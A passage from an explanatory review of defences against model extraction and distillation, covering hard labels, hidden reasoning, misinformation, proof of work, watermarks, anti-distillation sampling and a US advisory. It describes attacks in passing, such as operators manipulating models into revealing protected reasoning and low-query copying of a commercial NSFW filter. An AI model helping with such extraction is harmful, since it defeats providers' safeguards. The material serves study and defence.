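Returning only hard labels gives the attacker still less information, but the effect depends on the attacker's data. When Shafran and colleagues' attacker had 500 CIFAR-10 training images and many images of random noise, losing the scores lowered the copy's accuracy by about 21 points. With 5,000 training images, the drop was about one point. Hard labels are most useful to a provider whose model is a public encoder with a thin private layer, since an attacker with full probabilities could solve for that layer exactly.

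Removing the scores may hurt honest customers more than it hurts a well-equipped attacker. Although the label is enough for someone sorting holiday photographs into albums, a website needs the score if it sends doubtful pictures to a human moderator or sets its own threshold, such as the 0.85 that Yu and colleagues used with Clarifai's NSFW filter.

### Hiding a language model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and training a copy on this text can improve it more than training on the answers alone. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an October 2026 article by 许 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports a test by Anthropic on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. Copies trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4%, and copies trained on summaries of it scored 71.8%. These figures don't show how much the summaries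 improved the copies, because they don't include the copies' scores before training.

Hiding a model's reasoning also withholds it from honest users. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that fear of distillation led Google to stop showing Gemini's reasoning, which some prominent early research had relied on. Hidden reasoning also does not always stay hidden. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (2026) describes operators who manipulated the company's models into revealing protected reasoning, without breaking into its systems.

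According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), early evidence suggests that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90% to 99%. Anthropic describes several of them. Accounts created after 31 August 2026 can't edit the history of a conversation with the newest models, and a two-stage classifier blocks attempts to extract the reasoning. Accounts that keep trying face tighter limits, and Anthropic now charges for requests that its most accurate safeguards block.

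These defences burden both providers and honest customers. Anthropic gave up what it calls meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens, and some developers had to update their software. The classifier wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of requests, but on a service with ten million honest requests a day, that could still mean several thousand blocked daily.

The 90% to 99% reduction in the amount of data may not make the copies proportionally worse. If a defence removed 99% of the exchanges in a campaign the size of MiniMax's, which had 13 million, 130,000 would remain. That is 260 times as many as the 500 questions used in the attacks on medical knowledge.

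### Wrong answers to unfamiliar inputs

Kariyappa and Qureshi introduced adaptive misinformation in 2020 for attackers who have little or no data like the target's. The service trains a second network to give the correct class a low probability, and blends its output with the target's:

answer = (1 − α) × real output + α × false output, with α = 1/(1 + e^(ν(c − τ))).

Here c is the target's confidence in its top class, τ is a threshold and ν sets how sharply the service switches between real and false answers. With τ at 0.7 and ν at 20, α is 0.02 at a confidence of 0.9, so the answer is almost entirely real. At a confidence of 0.5, α is 0.98 and the answer is almost entirely false. Kariyappa and Qureshi report that this lowered the accuracy of copies by up to 40%, while accuracy for honest customers fell by less than 0.5%.

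Honest customers fared much worse in Shafran and colleagues' experiment with false answers, where a threshold of 75% lowered the target's accuracy by about four points. One likely reason is that Kariyappa and Qureshi trained their targets to be less confident about unrelated pictures, which makes genuine inputs easier to separate from the rest.

An attacker with good data would receive few false answers. In Zhao and colleagues' traffic-sign test, the attacker sent the target's own training images, about which a target is normally very confident. The attacker in their flower test would have received more false answers, because at least 85 of the 102 kinds of flower in its collection were not among the target's classes. Choosing pictures that the substitute classifies with low confidence could also bring more false answers, because the target may have low confidence in them too. An attacker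 with in-distribution data could avoid much of this risk by choosing pictures at random, and would lose only a point or two of fidelity.

Reliably detecting unfamiliar inputs is hard. Shafran and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Tramèr that detecting adversarial inputs robustly is as hard as classifying them robustly. The proof converts a detector that works within a distance ε of an input into a classifier that works within ε/2, though the classifier is very slow. Since nobody knows how to build highly robust classifiers for ordinary photographs, a provider shouldn't expect a detector that an attacker can't fool.

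### Altering every answer

Other methods change the scores for all inputs. Orekondy and colleagues' prediction poisoning alters them in the way that most misdirects the substitute's training. In the earlier example, the target rated a photograph 0.7 cat, 0.2 dog and 0.1 fox, and the substitute gave 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Training moves the substitute's raw scores in proportion to the difference, which is 0.3 for cat, −0.2 for dog and −0.1 for fox. If the service returns 0.42, 0.18 and 0.40 instead, the differences are 0.02, −0.22 and 0.20. "Cat" is still the top class, but training now raises the substitute's fox score much more than its cat score.

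An attacker can ignore the altered scores and keep only the top class. A method that never changes the top class therefore can't hinder the attacker more than hard labels would, and hard labels barely hinder an attacker with good data. The altered scores also mislead the customer who relies on a threshold of 0.85, leaving that customer worse off than with hard labels.

To do more, the service has to give some wrong labels. Zheng and colleagues' method adds random errors near the target's decision boundary, using differential privacy, a mathematical way of limiting how much an output reveals. It targets attackers who search for the boundary, as in the binary search for a threshold. If answers within 0.01 of the threshold are often wrong, the attacker can't easily locate the threshold more precisely than that. Customers with borderline inputs get the same errors. If 2% of honest inputs fall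 in the zone and the service reverses 40% of the answers there, up to 0.8% of honest inputs get a new wrong answer. A copier who sends ordinary photographs would get about the same share of wrong labels, which is too small to matter much.

### Making each query cost work

In 2022, Dziedzic and colleagues proposed making customers solve a computing puzzle, called a proof of work, before they can read each answer. In a typical puzzle, the customer must find a number that, when combined with a given text and put through a scrambling function, produces a binary result starting with a set number of zeros. Trial and error is the only known way to find one, so a puzzle with 20 zeros takes about a million (2²⁰) attempts, and each extra zero doubles the work.

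The service adjusts the difficulty to how much information the customer's queries reveal, again measured with tools from differential privacy. Dziedzic and colleagues report that this can increase an attacker's computing effort up to 100-fold while at most doubling that of ordinary customers.

Zhao and colleagues argue that their attack needs too few queries for proof of work to stop it, and a rough calculation supports them. Suppose the puzzle takes an honest customer one second per query and an attacker 100. The 1,800 queries used on Clarifai's NSFW filter would then take one computer 50 hours, while a data-free attack with 20 million queries would take 63 years. An honest customer who classifies ten million pictures a month would need four computers running all the time, which is far more work than the 1,800-query attack requires.

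Their argument leaves out the adjustment of puzzle difficulty. The attack sends the pictures on which the substitute is least certain, and the service may rate these as especially revealing and set harder puzzles for them. But even puzzles ten times harder would take only about three weeks on one computer, or a day on 21. Raising the price also fails, because even at ten times Clarifai's price, the 1,800 queries would cost only $21.60.

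### Proving that a classifier is a copy

A provider that can't prevent copying may want to prove later that a rival's model is a copy. The usual watermark for a classifier is a set of secret inputs with unusual answers. For example, the owner might train the model to answer "ship" for any picture with a small square in one corner. A copier never sends such pictures, so a copy trained on the original model's answers may not learn this response.

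Entangled watermarks, published by Jia and colleagues in 2021, address this by training the target to use the same internal features for the secret pictures as for real ships. A copy that learns to recognise ships from the target's answers then tends to learn the secret response too. In their tests, an owner could claim ownership with 95% confidence after fewer than 100 queries to the copy, and the watermark lowered the target's accuracy by less than 0.81 points on average. Zhao and colleagues mention this method as a possible countermeasure. But their substitute learns most of its features before it receives any of the target's answers, so it might not acquire the shared features the watermark depends on.

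The strength of such evidence depends on how often a model that is not a copy would give the same label. Suppose a suspected copy labels 8 of 20 secret pictures "ship". If an independent model gives that label to 10% of such pictures, it would label 8 or more of the 20 "ship" by chance about once in 2,400 cases. If the square looks like a sail and the rate is 40%, it would do so in 58% of cases.

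*False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2024) shows that a dishonest accuser can exploit this by searching for inputs that fool many independently trained models in the same way, then presenting them as a watermark. The false claims succeeded against every scheme of the common type that the researchers examined, and against a commercial Amazon service. As a safeguard, the owner could register the secret inputs before the suspected model exists, but an accuser could prepare false ones in advance too, so a judge would also have to check that the inputs don't work on unrelated models.

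Dataset inference, from Maini and colleagues (2021), is a way to detect a copied model without a watermark. A classifier usually places its training examples further from its decision boundary than similar examples it has never seen, and a copy tends to inherit this difference. The owner measures these distances for both groups of examples in the suspected model and tests whether the gap is larger than chance would explain. Maini and colleagues report more than 99% confidence after revealing only 50 training examples.

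This test can show that a model benefited from the owner's training data, but not how. A classifier trained on the same public dataset, without any queries to the target, would show the same gap. This matters for attackers with prior knowledge, because an attacker who holds the target's training set could have trained on it without using the target. More seriously, *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (2022) found that the test can also wrongly flag a model as stolen when it was trained on entirely separate examples from the same distribution, such as an honest competitor's photographs of the same kinds of flower.

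### Provenance signals in text

A language model's provider can put the watermark in the answers themselves. In one common scheme, the preceding few tokens and a secret key determine a favoured quarter of the vocabulary, and the service adds 2 to the raw score of every token in it. If the favoured tokens would otherwise have a combined probability of 25%, they now have

0.25e² / (0.25e² + 0.75) ≈ 71%.

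Readers don't notice the watermark, but anyone with the key can count the favoured tokens. In 1,000 tokens of unmarked text, about 250 are favoured, with a standard deviation of about 14. A copy trained on marked answers may produce favoured tokens slightly more often, and 300 in 1,000 would be strong evidence of such training. Sander and colleagues showed in 2024 that copies can inherit this bias, and they call the watermark "radioactive".

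Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested whether the signal reaches copies made with 1,000 queries. The table gives the p-value of the test, the probability of seeing so many favoured tokens if there were no watermark:

| Attack | Copy trained on unmarked answers | Copy trained on marked answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 0.355 | 0.324 |
| SODA | 0.028 | 0.177 |
| Li, Yuan and colleagues' method | 0.000000026 | 0.000000025 |

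Only the marked copies should have low values. At the usual 5% threshold, the test would miss the marked copies from the first two attacks and wrongly flag the unmarked SODA copy. The last row is the most worrying, because of the unmarked copy's very low value. If the test worked as intended, a copy that had never seen marked text would get a value that low only about once in 40 million cases. Repetition is one possible cause, since the test treats tokens as independent and a model that repeats a phrase produces the same favoured tokens each time.

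Two other signals, GINSEW and antidistillation fingerprinting, did no better. GINSEW hides a regular wave in the probabilities from which the service samples, and antidistillation fingerprinting favours tokens that a copy is likely to learn. The wave was practically undetectable in every copy, and the strongest fingerprint had a p-value of 0.88. The watermark and both signals left the copies' accuracy within 0.7 points of the unmarked versions. A thousand answers may be too few for a copy to pick up a faint preference, in which case making few queries also protects the attacker here.

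Some attackers rewrite the answers before training on them. Liu and colleagues tried paraphrasing and translation into French and back. On text with the "radioactive" watermark, paraphrasing lowered the copy's accuracy from 58.1% to 56.1%, and translation lowered it to 48.6%. Rewriting can reduce accuracy more than the watermark did. It also gave the attacker no benefit in this test, because the watermark was not significantly detectable in the copy even without rewriting (p = 0.309).

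DuFFin compares a suspected copy's answers to 508 multiple-choice questions with the target's, without marking the target's answers. Two of the three copies agreed with the target on about 25% of the questions, and the third on 47%. Four models that had not learned from the target's answers agreed with it on between 28% and 71%. When each copy was paired with each of these models, the copy agreed with the target more often in only 2 of the 12 pairs, far fewer than the 6 expected by chance. The test was hard because three of the four models came from the target's own Qwen family. But a provider would face the same difficulty in court, because capable models agree whenever they are right.

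### Making text less useful for training

Anti-distillation methods try to keep an answer readable while making it a poor lesson. Liu and colleagues tested three. Antidistillation sampling (ADS) steers the model towards tokens that would increase a copy's error on later tasks. DOGe retrains the target's last layer to produce answers that mislead copies, and Trace Rewriting has a model rewrite each complete answer before the customer sees it. The table gives the average accuracy of copies made with 1,000 queries:

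| Attack | No defence | ADS | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 57.6% | 56.8% | 56.6% | 57.3% |
| SODA | 57.7% | 58.3% | 57.5% | 57.1% |
| Li, Yuan and colleagues' method | 63.3% | 59.8% | 63.8% | 62.6% |

Only one of the nine combinations lowered the copy's accuracy by much more than a point, and two raised it slightly. The largest drop was 3.5 points, when ADS was used against the question-generating attack, perhaps because that attack trained its copy at ten times the learning rate used for plain imitation, so the copy absorbed more of whatever the answers contained. The benchmark measures only the copies, so it doesn't show how these changes affect honest customers.

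*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that preserves the quality of each answer and changes only the random numbers a language model uses to choose among possible answers. Suppose the model solves a certain kind of problem with algebra when the number is below 0.7 and with geometry otherwise. If ten accounts ask about such a problem, about seven normally receive algebra and three geometry. Under the new method, the random number depends on the topic of the question and on how many times the account has asked about that topic. Ten accounts asking for the first time therefore get the same number, say 0.42, and all receive algebra. Each customer still has a 70% chance of algebra, and a customer who asks again gets a fresh number.

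An attacker with many accounts thus collects less varied data. With K accounts and T queries per account, the usual bound on the gap between a copy's error in training and on new inputs is proportional to 1/√(KT). In the simplest version of the defence, it is proportional to 1/√T, which makes it about seven times larger (√50) for an attacker with 50 accounts. In the full version, the increase depends on the range of relevant questions, since accounts that ask about different topics don't share random numbers. Diao and colleagues report that the defence made copies worse in tests on images, mathematics and programming.

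The method doesn't stop an attacker who uses only one account, because that attacker by design receives exactly what an honest customer receives. It also doesn't apply to ordinary image classifiers, which don't use random numbers to answer. The method is "lossless" only for a customer with one account. A company whose employees ask similar questions from separate accounts would also get less varied answers.

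### Wasting the attacker's queries

In *Let Them Steal*, Dai and Dong (2026) designed a trap for attacks that draw new questions from earlier answers, as Li, Yuan and colleagues' method does. For each domain, they prepared 1,500 concepts that are real but nearly useless for the tests an attacker cares about, such as the ancient medical theory of the four humours. When a session looks suspicious, the service still answers correctly but adds a sentence that mentions one of these concepts. If the attacker asks about it, the reply leads to three more such concepts.

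The service gives each query a suspicion score, starting from 0.20. It adds 0.15 if the query has at least eight tokens, up to 0.15 for words such as "define" and "explain", and up to 0.35 as the session continues. A query with both features passes the threshold of 0.6 at the 72nd question of a 500-question session. The amount added as the session continues depends on how many questions the attacker can ask in total, which a real provider would have to guess.

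Dai and Dong also prove a lower bound on the expected share of the remaining queries that the trap absorbs, assuming that the substitute finds its concepts at least as puzzling as real ones. If the attacker has f questions waiting, each added sentence introduces k trap concepts, and n queries remain, the bound is

1 − (1 − k/(f + k))ⁿ.

It is about 95% with 97 questions waiting, three new concepts and 100 queries left. When GPT-4.1 was the target in the experiments, the copies' agreement with it fell by only 6.2% on average. A copy can lose most of its later queries but little of its ability, because it often gains the most from the first few dozen answers and started with much of the subject knowledge.

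The defence did not lower honest users' accuracy on test questions. But a medical student who asks many long questions beginning with "explain" could also receive remarks about humours, and an accuracy score wouldn't reflect this. Attackers can delay the trap by splitting their queries across sessions. Attackers who bring their own questions largely avoid it, because they don't take new ones from the answers. The trap therefore works best against an attacker who knows little about the domain.

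### What to disclose about the model

A provider also decides how much to publish about its model. Zhao and colleagues found that most services describe what their models do, including the categories they recognise, in enough detail for an attacker to collect suitable pictures. Customers need the same description to decide whether to buy, so there is little point in hiding it.

The owner can usually disclose the name of the architecture, since matching it changes the fidelity of an ordinary copy by about a point. Naming a public training dataset is riskier because the attacker can then download original data, and in the CIFAR-10 tests one original image helped the attacker as much as roughly four to eight images from another source. Knowing the exact public base model helps an attacker most when the owner has left it frozen and the service returns probabilities. An attacker may guess a popular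 base model anyway, so fine-tuning the whole network or returning hard labels is safer than relying on secrecy.

Secrecy also causes problems for people who have no wish to copy the model. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model needs to know which patients were in the training data, and a researcher looking for bias needs to know where the pictures came from. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. A summary of sources can meet many of these needs without releasing the examples, but if the sources are public, an attacker can use the summary to find them.

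### The US agencies' advice

The September 2026 advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI recommends that American AI companies take three steps immediately: detect suspicious accounts and prompts, subtly alter the responses to suspected distillers, and share intelligence with other companies. Its warning signs include new accounts that go straight to maximum usage and volumes typical of a large business. Both signs fit campaigns of millions of requests, but an attack with 1,800 queries would show neither.

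SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports advice that a company responding to a suspected distiller might reduce the depth of the reasoning, give a different but correct line of reasoning, or vary the style. Under this advice, the company should not tell the suspected distiller, who could then switch to another account, but it should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators when it changes their responses.

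Keeping the change secret may be difficult. The advisory says the Chinese companies use sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures and automatically switch to another route when a provider blocks them. If a provider altered an honest customer's answers by mistake, the customer would also find it hard to notice or contest. As SecureWorld points out, a business or benchmarking team that sends many requests can resemble a distiller, and heavy users may now wonder whether they are getting the full model.

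Sharing intelligence would help with campaigns that spread their requests over several providers. Anthropic makes a similar case, according to 许, warning that distillers will otherwise move to the least protected model. But the companies compete with one another, and SecureWorld notes that the advisory doesn't say who would organise the exchange or what legal protection participants would have.
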